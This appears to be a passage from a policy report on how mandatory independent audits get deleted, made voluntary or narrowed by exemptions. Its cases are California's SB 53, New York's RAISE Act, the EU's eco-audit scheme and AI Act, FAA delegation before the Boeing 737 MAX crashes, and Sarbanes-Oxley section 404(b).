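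The committee also recorded each organization's formal position:

| Organization | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Encode Justice, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action | Sponsor | Sponsor |
| Common Sense Media, SEIU California, Center for Human-Compatible AI | Support | Support |
| Anthropic | None listed | Support |
| California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Computer & Communications Industry Association, Insights Association | Oppose unless amended | Oppose unless amended |
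| Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Oppose | Oppose |
| Business Software Association, Consumer Technology Association, Los Angeles County Business Federation | None listed | Oppose |

OpenAI, Google and Meta appear on neither list, though large companies often let trade associations take positions for them. By September, none of the July opponents had moved to neutral, and three more groups had joined them. The staff cautioned that some organizations might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. Anthropic's support was the only visible gain among developers.

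### The RAISE Act lost its audit before it passed

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in New York in March 2025. In an accompanying memo, he listed four things AI labs need to do, including having a third party review their safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

His clause was much more demanding than California's. The auditor would have checked compliance with the bill's central section, which required "appropriate safeguards" and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The report had to carry the lead auditor's signature and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. The Attorney General could ask for an unredacted copy. The clause was weakest on independence, since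 it called for an "independent audit" consistent with "best practices" but had no specific rules on fees or financial ties.

Legislators removed the audit duty before the bill passed, although commentators sometimes include it among the provisions Governor Hochul negotiated out of the bill that December. The version that both houses passed on June 12, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has no audit duty, and its definition of permitted redactions no longer includes the term "audit report," which was in the March version. MultiState also says an amendment removed the duty before passage.

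The New York Assembly printed amended versions of the bill on May 16 and June 9 (Open States, 2025). The California committee's outdated footnote links to the May version as one that required audits. If the staff read that version correctly, the clause was removed on June 9, three days before the vote. The Senate printed its matching version the same day (Open States, *S 6953*, 2025).

Other parts of the bill changed between March and June:

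- The March text required a safety protocol to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. In June the protocol only had to "enable" the developer or a third party to comply with the act. This edit would have made any later audit harder, since an auditor can't test a vague promise.
- Fines had been up to 5 percent of the cost of computing power used to train the developer's frontier models for a first violation, and 15 percent for later ones. They became flat maximums of $10 million and $30 million. The flat figures are lower for any developer that had spent more than $200 million on that computing, and higher for one that had spent less.
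- The whistleblower section went. Bores's office believed that existing New York labor law already covered most of the same conduct.
- A few provisions got stricter. The testing procedure, for instance, now had to consider whether a model could evade its developer's control.

MultiState gives Bores's reason for dropping the whistleblower section but none for the audits.

### Hochul's rewrite

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. She had proposed replacing the bill's text with California's, and according to MultiState, she had also reportedly threatened a veto. The chapter amendment that followed repeals the article legislators had passed in June and replaces it with a new one, according to the New York State Senate text.

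San Francisco Public Press (2026) compared the documents and found that the industry-friendly provisions added to the new version were about a 95 percent match with California's text. The new version removed the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and it no longer covered "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. It also delayed the start date from March 2026 to January 2027.

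New York kept or added some provisions that California lacks. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will oversee the law and have the power to write rules. The office may consider further reporting requirements, so it might ask for some of the information that an audit would have produced.

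The New York bill was weakened despite its popularity. San Francisco Public Press cites polls in which 84 percent of New Yorkers supported it, and reports that 73 of the 79 letters sent to legislators were in favor. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the Senate version, said the governor's office had insisted on the California approach: "We could not get them to see our point of view on that."

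Hochul's insistence on copying California's law suggests that New York's audit requirement would have been at risk even if legislators had kept it in June. California had dropped its own audit requirement in August, and that deletion probably mattered in New York too, because by December California's law was the template. If California had kept its 2030 audit clause, New York's sponsors could have asked for it as part of the model Hochul wanted to copy.

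### What the industry spent, and when

Many accounts of these bills focus on the large sums of money involved. San Francisco Public Press reports that Leading the Future, a super PAC, had more than $100 million in backing from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other business leaders. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend without limit. Meta put $65 million into two others, which mostly supported pro-technology candidates in California and opposed AI legislation that the company considered burdensome. OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties over the previous year, according to Transformer.

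In New York, the American Innovators Network, another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $100,000 on digital ads in the weeks before Hochul's deadline. It also sent text messages warning that the RAISE Act would destroy jobs. Leading the Future donated to Hochul's reelection campaign and worked against Bores, who was running for Congress. Gounardes said he felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the negotiations.

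The bill's supporters also raised money for Hochul's campaign. A fundraiser Bores co-hosted in October 2025 drew AI experts and software engineers and brought in nearly $250,000. Hochul later raised funds in San Francisco with help from Julie Samuels, who heads the trade group Tech:NYC, and Ron Conway, an investor who is one of Leading the Future's main funders. Both organizations had lobbied against the bill.

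Most of this spending came too late to explain why New York's bill lost its audit clause. Legislators removed that clause in early June, and Leading the Future launched in August. Its campaign may well have helped produce the December rewrite, but the bill no longer required audits by then. The timing fits better in California, where Leading the Future and Meta's California committee both launched shortly before the August 29 amendments. A new fund of that size could influence legislators before it spent anything, though nobody has shown that it changed this clause.

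### Who asked for the deletions

The best available evidence of why the audit clause was removed in California is the staff's phrase "to address opposition concerns." It appears in an official document from the committee that had written the clause, dated days after the cut. The phrase rules out an unrelated drafting reason, but it does not identify the opponents or show whether any of them had asked for the audits to be removed.

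The nearest thing to a list of demands is the letter that the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies sent on July 12. Many of the later changes match it:

- The coalition objected to the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered, and the power went.
- It wanted transparency reports to rely on existing model documentation and to give only a high-level account of evaluations and any third-party involvement. The September text did roughly that.
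- It wanted to exclude publicly available information and minor contributions to harm, and new exemptions covered both.
- It objected to counting contractors as employees for whistleblower purposes, though it suggested protecting them under a different label. The amendment simply dropped them.

The coalition did not get a 60-day period to correct violations or coverage based on a model's risk instead of the developer's size. It was still asking for both in September. The letter couldn't have mentioned audits, because the committee proposed them a few days later, and they had been removed by the time of the coalition's next published letter. Given this pattern, the audits were probably removed in the same negotiation, but the published letters don't cover the six weeks when this would have happened.

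Transformer heard that companies in those weeks were complaining mostly in private, in Wiener's office, about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. The first two complaints would obviously have applied to an audit requirement. On August 11, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state law if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Such a rule could have let OpenAI avoid a California audit without objecting to one.

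San Francisco Public Press filed a public records request for Wiener's contacts with industry representatives. Wiener did not respond, and legislative officials declined to release the documents. California's Legislative Open Records Act exempts lawmakers' correspondence, so if anyone asked for the deletion by email, that email could stay secret indefinitely.

It is unclear whether Anthropic influenced the removal of the audit requirement from SB 53. The company spent $200,000 on lobbying to influence the bill, according to state records that San Francisco Public Press examined. In its letter of support, Anthropic praised "disclosure requirements rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill, and said that SB 53 put the working group's principle of "trust but verify" into practice. The privacy committee had used the same slogan to argue for audits, and Transformer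 considered the bill without them more "trust" than "verify". The letter shows that Anthropic was content to support the bill without audits, but neither the letter nor the lobbying total shows whether the company had asked for their removal, opposed it or taken no position.

There is even less evidence from New York. The bill's versions show when the audit clause was deleted to within a few weeks, and probably to the day, but no list of concessions like California's accompanies them. Ordinary end-of-session bargaining could explain the deletion just as well as industry pressure.

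### Whether dropping the audits bought a law

Supporters of the compromise can point out that it produced a law. SB 1047, which included audits, liability and a new state board, failed. Newsom signed SB 53, which has none of these, on September 29, 2025, and it legally requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Wiener said his "light touch" bill balanced safety with innovation. Gounardes defended the New York deal in similar terms, and San Francisco Public Press reports that he was happy with the outcome but expected to return to the subject.

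The deletion also had no immediate effect, because no California audit would have taken place before 2030. Legislators had more than four years to put the clause back. If the choice was between an enforceable disclosure law now and another veto, it was reasonable to give up an audit that was years away and mostly confidential.

It is less clear that this was the choice. Newsom's stated reasons for the 2024 veto concerned scope and evidence, and his own working group had endorsed third-party assessment. The audits would have started well after he left office. SB 53 also had ample votes, passing the Assembly by 59 to 7. That margin may partly reflect the cuts, but the privacy committee had approved the version with audits without a single vote against. If there was an obstacle, it was the governor's signature, and Newsom has not said publicly that he would have refused to sign the bill because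 of the audit clause. Thirteen changes went through together, so nobody can tell which of them made the difference.

The late start date can also be used to argue against the deletion. Critics said the auditing profession was too immature, and the committee had already addressed that objection by delaying the requirement until 2030. Removing that deadline took away an incentive that was supposed to help the profession mature, so a legislature that returns to the question in 2029 may hear the same objection. The argument that legislators could add audits later works only if auditors appear without a mandate.

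Early concessions did not protect the rest of New York's bill. Legislators gave up the audits and the whistleblower section in June, which may have helped the bill through the legislature, but Hochul still demanded a rewrite in December.

Gounardes returned to the subject in May 2026, when he introduced the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which would add yearly third-party verification to the RAISE Act. Illinois enacted its own audit requirement that July, and California's legislators also took up the subject again that year. The New York proposal is narrower than Bores's original clause in some ways. The verifier would mainly check whether the developer followed its own framework, and the public would get a summary instead of a redacted report. The proposal is stricter about independence, because payment could not depend on the findings and, from 2029, developers could use only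 state-accredited verifiers. The verifier would also check whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk matched the findings.

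## How outside audits become voluntary schemes or self-assessment

Legislators in California and New York deleted the audit requirement, which is easy to see by comparing versions of the bills. The change is harder to spot when legislators keep much of the audit procedure but make it voluntary or let companies assess themselves, because the law still has provisions for audits or assessments.

The European Union made environmental audits voluntary in 1993, and the United States has gradually handed much of aircraft certification to the companies that build the aircraft. Both changes have been in place long enough to show results. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, relies on self-assessment for most of the AI systems it classes as high-risk.

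### The EU's eco-audit

In December 1990, the environment department of the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, circulated a plan for mandatory environmental audits of industrial sites. Becke (2004), in *Indirect Regulation*, traces the plan to a paper by the International Chamber of Commerce and to American experience with compliance audits. According to Farmer (2012), in the *Manual of European Environmental Policy*, the earliest drafts applied the requirement to certain industries and to installations above a certain size, much as the AI bills single out large developers.

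Industry associations rejected the European Commission's plan for eco-audits because the audits would be mandatory. Several member states also objected, and a compulsory scheme would have taken a lot of resources. Business groups and some governments were already attacking EU environmental law as a burden, and environmental groups said it was poorly enforced. Britain was instead promoting self-regulation by companies and more information for the public, and the Commission was receptive. It rewrote the plan as a voluntary scheme and formally proposed it in March 1992, according to CORDIS's *Eco-audit*.

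This concession won over most opponents, unlike the cuts to SB 53 in California. Becke reports that most industry federations and every member state except Germany welcomed the voluntary version. German industry still worried about trade secrets and thought it unfair that companies in countries with laxer standards would earn the same certificate. The German government wanted to require participants to obey environmental law, which Britain at first resisted. Germany could delay a majority vote but not block it, so it gave way in March 1993 in return for that requirement and some smaller concessions.

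The result was the Eco-Management and Audit Scheme (EMAS), which opened to companies in April 1995. A company that joins reviews its environmental impacts, sets up a management system, has the system audited at least every three years, and publishes a statement of its performance. Its own staff may do the audit, but an independent verifier, accredited under a state-supervised system, must then check the management system and validate the statement. Authorities can suspend or remove participants that break the rules. EMAS is therefore fairly strong on criteria, publicity and consequences, but weak on coverage because no company has to join.

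| Date | Registered organizations | Registered sites |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | 4,531 | 8,112 |
| May 2026 | 4,450 | 20,458 |

The 2012 figures are from Farmer, and the 2026 figures are from the European Commission's *EMAS* (2026) statistics page. The number of organizations fell slightly over those 14 years, so the number of sites grew because organizations had more sites each, on average. The EU's law on industrial emissions covers roughly 50,000 large installations. Even if that law covered every EMAS site, EMAS would include less than half of those installations. Many EMAS sites are not covered by the law, because the scheme has been open to all kinds of organization, including local authorities, since 2001. How much coverage the EU lost by making the scheme voluntary depends on which industries and sizes a compulsory law would have included, so it can't be known exactly.

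Participation was also uneven. *Companies' participation in EMAS* (Glachant, Schucht and colleagues, 2002) called it "insignificant" outside Germany and Austria. By 2012, Germany, Italy and Spain had about 83 percent of the registered organizations. France and the Netherlands, which had both backed the voluntary version, had only 22 and 4 registered sites. Farmer notes that the countries offering companies the most generous incentives to register had some of the highest participation rates. In 2008, the Commission proposed more incentives, including tax breaks and less frequent government inspections. Reducing inspections would let a voluntary audit partly replace a compulsory check.

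EMAS also had to compete with an easier standard. In 1996, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 14001, which doesn't require a public environmental statement. It requires a company to keep improving its management system, whereas EMAS requires improvement in environmental performance. More companies chose ISO 14001, which led to pressure to relax EMAS. A review published in 2006 found that many of the people consulted thought EMAS should either offer companies substantial benefits or be scrapped, and that few wanted to make it mandatory.

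The scheme does seem to have helped at the sites that joined. Becke reviewed the research, which is mostly German, and found better environmental protection and better compliance with the law, although customers seldom rewarded companies for taking part. But companies that expect to pass an audit are more likely to volunteer for one, so these results are weak evidence about the sites that stayed out.

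### How the voluntary scheme became an argument against a compulsory audit

A 2024 revision of the EU's industrial emissions law eventually required operators of industrial sites to set up an environmental management system and have it audited. In December 2025, the Commission proposed to repeal the audit requirement and delay the deadline for setting up the systems from 2027 to 2030, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of some requirements and reduction of administrative burden*. The Commission's factsheet, *Environmental omnibus package* (2025), estimates that its changes to the industrial emissions rules would save businesses €170 million a year. It predicts "no significant environmental impact overall" from the wider package.

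The member states' negotiating text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the repeal on the grounds that schemes such as EMAS and ISO 14001 already include regular audits. This makes sense for sites in such schemes, but a site outside them could run a management system that no outsider ever audits. The member states seem to have noticed the problem, because they added a sentence allowing each country to impose its own audit requirement on those sites.

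The EU could instead have exempted sites with an EMAS or ISO 14001 certificate and kept the audit for the rest. Elsewhere, the Council's text similarly excuses certified operators from separately proving that their systems meet the law. The repeal would also help the largest refineries as much as small plants, which fits Coffee's account of retreat better than Romano's account of repair. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating in October 2026, according to BILL's *Simplification of some requirements and reduction of administrative burden* (2026), a legislative tracker.

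### Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that the design meets safety standards. This is government inspection rather than an independent audit, but the FAA delegates much of the work to people who act on its behalf while employed and paid by the manufacturer. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, defended the arrangement in testimony to Congress (*Statement of Daniel K. Elwell*). He said delegation in some form dated back to the 1920s, that Congress had continually expanded it since 1958, and that it was "critical" to certification.

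In 2003, Congress told the FAA to develop a way of certifying whole design organizations. The FAA responded in 2005 with Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers*. Under ODA, the FAA authorizes a company to run a unit that carries out certification tasks for the agency.

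*Congress has created a costly international patchwork quilt* (AirInsight, 2019), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, says that Boeing and other aerospace companies lobbied for further changes that became law in 2018. Previously, the FAA could decide whether to delegate a task or keep it. The new law made delegation the default and required the FAA to conduct an inspection or investigation before taking a task back from the manufacturer. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains that the law also directed the FAA to streamline certification and reduce delays, in part by making full use of delegation.

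Few voters would have noticed these clauses, which were part of the *FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018*, a large bill whose official title begins with protections for "certain sports medicine professionals". Culpepper's theory predicts that businesses will do well when few voters are paying attention.

The act became law on October 5, 2018. Twenty-four days later, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide for 20 months. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. AirInsight reports that Boeing made MCAS more aggressive late in development, that it apparently never submitted the changes to the FAA, and that the agency never fully analyzed the system.

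The FAA had already certified the 737 MAX under the older rules, so the 2018 law did not cause the crashes. The crashes are evidence about the delegation that came before the law, though other factors were also involved. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 116-579* lists concerns about delegation, pilot training, cockpit automation and how pilots respond to alerts and emergencies.

In December 2020, while the crashes were still in the news, Congress repealed two provisions of the 2018 act that had pushed the FAA to streamline certification and use delegation fully, according to Elias. The new law also made it illegal to interfere with employees who do certification work for the FAA, for example by putting undue pressure on them or giving them unrelated duties. Supervisors who do so can face civil penalties, according to Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management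 Reform*. The law required the FAA to appoint safety advisors to communicate with these employees throughout the process, and it gave manufacturers' staff whistleblower protection.

However, Congress still lets companies certify on the FAA's behalf, and the U.S. Code's *Organization designation authorizations* sets out how the FAA is to oversee them. The reform tried to make the employees who do this work more independent without replacing them with outsiders.

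### Which AI systems the EU lets companies assess themselves

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that a product meets legal requirements, before a company can sell a high-risk system in the EU. The developer can usually do the assessment itself, but some systems need one from a notified body, a private organization that an EU state authorizes to certify products.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
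|---|---|
| Software for hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, that fully follow official EU standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems for which those standards don't exist or weren't fully applied | A notified body |
| AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices | Usually a notified body, under the product's own law |

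In a self-assessment, the provider checks its quality-management system and compares its technical documents with the act's requirements. It also confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the AI system after sale match those documents. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, the label that shows a product meets EU rules. If a notified body takes part in the assessment, its identification number appears beside the mark, but the label otherwise looks the same. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, but only if regulators find the violation.

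According to the AI Act's preamble, most providers can assess themselves because professional certifiers had experience with product safety but much less with software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. EU legislators therefore limited outside certification at first and let the Commission extend it to the other listed uses later. Self-assessment was already the normal route in the Commission's 2021 proposal, so, unlike with EMAS, it did not replace an audit duty in an earlier published version.

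### Outside evaluation in the code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including the frontier models that the American bills cover. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws, are presumed to pose "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but the act doesn't require outside evaluation. The EU addressed outside evaluation in a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the act.

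Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies and other groups. The first two drafts came out in November and December 2024 (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). The third, in March 2025, contained 16 commitments on safety and security (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*). One was to obtain independent outside assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations. techUK (2025), a British trade association, singled out this use of external experts as an important part of the draft. Other industry bodies objected to "burdensome" external risk assessments, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*.

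The final code, published in July 2025, kept outside evaluation but moved the main requirement into an appendix and narrowed its wording. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a duty to have independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations. A risk assessment is broader because it can also consider whether a developer's safeguards and decisions are adequate. The final wording therefore requires outsiders to examine less of the company, although developers still have to assess the wider risks themselves.

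The code also lets a developer skip outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the code, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The first exemption avoids repeating expensive tests on a minor update, but it relies partly on comparing benchmark scores, which may miss a new kind of risk. The second accounts for the shortage of evaluators, but it also reduces developers' duty if the supply of evaluators doesn't grow.

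Developers that sign the code can expect a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty, as Andrews explains in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The code therefore covers more of its target industry than EMAS ever did, probably because there are few developers and the law behind the code is compulsory. Meta must still comply with the act, but it can choose another way to show that it does.

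### What the digital omnibus changed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through a "digital omnibus", one of ten packages to simplify different areas of EU law (Council of the European Union, 2026). The amendments mainly changed when rules would apply. The rules for listed uses such as hiring were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products in August 2027, but the official standards that providers needed were late. In May 2026, Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to postpone the rules to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

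A provider can decide that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list, for example if the system performs only a narrow task. The original act requires the provider to enter that decision in an EU database. The Commission also proposed to drop this small public check, but the agreement in May kept it.

The division between self-assessment and notified bodies stayed largely the same, but the delay could reduce the number of outside checks on biometric systems. Providers of these systems must use a notified body when official standards are missing, so they would have needed one if the rules had applied before the standards were ready. By December 2027, they may be able to follow the standards and assess themselves.

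At the end of 2026, the EU therefore has no general requirement for independent audits of frontier AI developers. Under the new timetable, providers of hiring or credit-scoring software won't have to complete even a self-assessment until December 2027. For general-purpose models, the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. This lets the EU check developers that don't sign the code, but only if the Commission chooses to.

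### Testing the case for substitution

The best argument for replacing outside audits with self-assessment is that the people available can get more checking done. A company's own engineers understand its product and can start work immediately. Outside auditors need time to learn, and if there are too few of them, safe products have to wait, as some medical device makers in the EU have found. An inexperienced auditor may also approve something dangerous and create false confidence.

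The 737 MAX is the strongest challenge to the argument from expertise. Boeing's engineers knew that MCAS had changed, but this knowledge apparently didn't reach the FAA. Better experts in the same position might not have helped, because they would still have depended on the company they were checking. Congress seems to have reached a similar conclusion in 2020, since it kept the expertise inside companies but tried to protect the experts.

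Delegation probably saved time on many aircraft that never had a serious problem. But the grounding shows that a company can lose far more time after a failure than a more careful review would have taken. Boeing at least had a strong commercial reason to avoid another grounding. An AI developer may have less reason to be careful if most of the harm from its model would fall on other people.

The shortage of auditors is a better argument, particularly for the AI Act. EMAS, a voluntary scheme, created a new profession of environmental verifiers, which suggests that such schemes can help relieve a shortage. But EMAS stayed voluntary after that profession existed, and three decades later the EU cited it as a reason to repeal a compulsory audit. By then a temporary shortage was much less relevant, but opposition to compulsory audits remained.

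Under the AI Act, the Commission can extend outside certification to more AI systems without a new law, but it must first consider whether notified bodies, which do the certifying, have enough capacity. These bodies have little reason to hire AI specialists while few systems need their approval, so a shortage of specialists could continue to justify self-assessment. The EU accepted the risk of having too few auditors when it required very large online platforms to undergo yearly independent audits before an established market for those audits existed.

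## How exemptions, delays and lighter checks shrink a mandate

A law can still require audits while exemptions and delays reduce the number of companies that must undergo them, and lighter checks reduce what the audits can find. These changes attract less notice than a repeal, and some of them fix real faults in the law.

The most fully documented case is section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the internal-controls rule that Romano criticizes. Economists have spent two decades measuring the savings and losses from its exemptions. Similar steps have reduced outside testing of children's products in the United States and checks on companies' sustainability reports in the EU.

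### Small companies never had to comply with section 404(b)

Internal controls are the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test them and give an opinion. A company exempt from 404(b) still has its accounts audited and publishes its managers' assessment, but no outsider has to say whether the controls work.

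Whether a company needs the auditor's opinion depends mainly on its public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. According to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), rules adopted in 2003 required companies with a float of $75 million or more to start complying in 2004 and smaller ones in 2005. The larger companies started in 2004, but the SEC kept postponing the date for the smaller ones. It cites seven releases between February 2004 and October 2009 that extended deadlines. Its initial reason was that small companies might find it harder to prepare the managers' report, which was a better reason to delay the managers' assessment than the auditor's.

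In July 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act made the exemption permanent for companies with a float below $75 million, which made up about 60 percent of reporting companies at the time. None of them had ever had to comply, so their shareholders did not lose an auditor's opinion and their auditors did not lose any fees.

The audit itself had meanwhile become lighter. In 2007, the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, adopted a standard that dropped procedures it considered unnecessary, and the SEC's staff found in 2011 that compliance costs had fallen significantly since then. Dodd-Frank had required the SEC to look for ways to reduce the burden on companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million. The staff recommended keeping the audit for these companies, citing "strong evidence" that it made financial reporting more reliable. The lighter standard made the audit less thorough, but it probably also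 helped keep mid-sized companies covered, because it weakened the case for exempting them.

Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012), in *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, found that small companies still paid proportionately more than larger ones under the new standard. They added that this doesn't prove the costs exceeded the benefits.

### Exemptions for new companies and low revenues

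The JOBS Act of 2012 exempted "emerging growth companies", which are newly listed companies with revenue below $1 billion, a threshold since raised with inflation to $1.235 billion. Most new listings qualify. The exemption lasts for up to five years after a company first sells shares to the public, and ends early if its float reaches $700 million. A task force that included venture capitalists, executives, bankers and securities lawyers had proposed this kind of "on-ramp" to encourage more companies to list.

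An on-ramp reduces coverage less than a permanent exemption does, because it eventually ends for each company. But by 2018 Congress was considering bills to extend the on-ramp from five years to ten and to exempt companies with low revenue, according to freewritings.law (2018), a securities-law blog. The on-ramp is still five years, but in 2020 the SEC exempted companies with annual revenue below $100 million and a float below $700 million. Many of these were biotechnology companies that spend years developing a drug before they sell anything. One told the SEC that the exemption would save it about $1 million in 2020, which it would spend on research.

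The SEC could do this without a vote in Congress because Dodd-Frank, in 2010, exempted any company that was not an "accelerated" or "large accelerated" filer and left the SEC to define both terms. The SEC can therefore change which companies need an audit by changing the definitions.

In May 2026, the SEC proposed to use that power on a much larger scale. The proposal would require the auditor's opinion only from companies that have had a float of at least $2 billion for two years running and have filed public reports for at least five years.

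| Date | Companies exempted | Share of companies exempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, after repeated delays | Float below $75 million | About 60 percent |
| 2012 | Newly listed, with revenue below $1 billion, for up to five years | Most new listings |
| 2020 | Revenue below $100 million and float below $700 million | About 54 percent in 2024, counting all exemptions |
| 2026 (proposed) | Float below $2 billion, or less than five years of public reporting | About 81 percent |

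The 54 percent figure follows from the SEC's company counts for 2024. It is lower than the 2010 figure even though the exemptions had widened, probably in part because the $75 million threshold did not change while share prices rose. When a threshold is not adjusted for inflation, a mandate slowly covers more companies, which gives regulators a fair reason to revisit the threshold. But adjusting the $75 million threshold for inflation would have raised it to about $135 million.

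### Who would benefit from the 2026 proposal

The SEC estimates that 1,596 companies would no longer need the auditor's opinion, more than half of those that need one now. The exempted companies would include 964 in the SEC's largest current category, for companies with floats of $700 million or more.

George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, told the SEC that these companies "cannot plausibly be characterized as small". Georgiev (2026) gives the example of GE Vernova, an energy equipment company that General Electric spun off, which has about 75,000 employees and a float of $144 billion. Its auditor already reports on its controls, but it would become exempt because it has been filing its own reports for less than five years. Reddit and GE HealthCare would also become exempt. This may be a drafting flaw, which Georgiev suggests fixing by letting companies already in the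 top category stay there. That fix would still leave out established companies with floats between $700 million and $2 billion.

The SEC's main reassurance is that the companies still covered would account for 93.5 percent of the total public float. Georgiev objects that the SEC is treating investors as if they all owned the whole market, when the test under securities law is what an investor needs to know about each company. An investor who holds one company with weak controls gains little from good controls at another.

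The SEC also expects lower costs to lead more companies to list and stay listed, though its own review of the research is less encouraging. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), for example, concluded that regulatory costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies. Other researchers attribute the fall to mergers, the growth of private capital, and large funds' loss of interest in small listings.

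### What happened at the $75 million line

Nobody knows exactly what a 404(b) audit costs, because auditors charge one fee for auditing both the accounts and the controls. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates spending and programs for Congress, followed 98 companies as they lost their exemption. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year of the change and then leveled off, according to the GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). The GAO warns that the sample does not represent all listed companies.

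The median cost of $219,000 a year is about 0.3 percent of a $75 million float (the value of shares held by outsiders) and about 0.01 percent of a $2 billion float. Larger companies pay more than the median, but even $1 million would be only 0.05 percent of a $2 billion float.

Peter Iliev used the $75 million cutoff as a natural experiment in a 2010 paper. Companies just above the cutoff were much like those just below it, except that they needed an audit of their controls, so a difference between the groups was probably due to the rule. According to the SEC's summary, the companies that had to comply paid significantly more for their audits and had lower stock returns, which suggests that for small companies the costs outweighed the benefits. Gates and Leuschner's 2007 review for the research organization RAND, *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*, had already found "qualified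 support" for the view that the act hurt small companies, at least at first.

Both studies cover the early years. According to Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, supporters of 404(b) argued that costs would fall once companies had set up their systems and only had to maintain them. Iliev's result is therefore good evidence for the delays but weaker evidence for a permanent exemption that came after the lighter standard.

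The delays provided another test because companies have different financial year-ends, so the same announcement gave some a longer reprieve than others. Ivy Zhang reported in 2007 that among the smallest companies, with a median market value of $22 million, those with the longer reprieve gained 1.3 percent in value relative to the rest. Among larger companies, with a median value of $509 million, she found no significant difference. Investors apparently thought the audit was a real burden on tiny companies and cared much less about it at mid-sized ones.

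A cutoff also gives companies a reason to stay below it. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman (2009) found that exempt companies invested less than comparable companies, paid out more cash to shareholders, and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which can hold down a share price. Some companies therefore gave up growth to keep the exemption.

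This behavior shows that managers disliked the audit, but not whether they disliked its cost or its scrutiny. It also seems to have faded, as Dhammika Dharmapala found many companies clustered just below $75 million from 2003 to 2009 and almost no clustering from 2010 to 2015. A permanent exemption should have made staying below the threshold more attractive, so the decline may mean that companies minded the audit less as it got cheaper. But Ewens and colleagues found clustering below three size thresholds over the longer period from 1992 to 2018. The SEC acknowledges that companies could start to cluster below a new $2 billion threshold.

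### Working through the cost-benefit sum

A full assessment has to weigh the fees that exempt companies save against the problems their auditors would have caught. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated both in dollars for exempt companies from 2007 to 2014.

| | 2007–2014 |
|---|---|
| Audit fees saved | $388 million |
| Lower operating performance at companies that left weak controls unrepaired | $719 million |
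| Net loss from these two items | $331 million |
| Fall in market value that came late because companies had not disclosed weak controls | $935 million |

The $935 million does not belong in the same sum, because the shares would have fallen anyway once investors learned about the weak controls. The exemption changed when they fell. People who bought in the meantime overpaid the people who sold to them. That is unfair to the buyers and makes share prices less reliable, but most of the loss is a transfer from one group of investors to another. Compliance Week, a trade publication, reported that exempt companies were losing more than they saved "in terms of lower operating performance and market values". The first item alone supports that conclusion, though by a much smaller margin.

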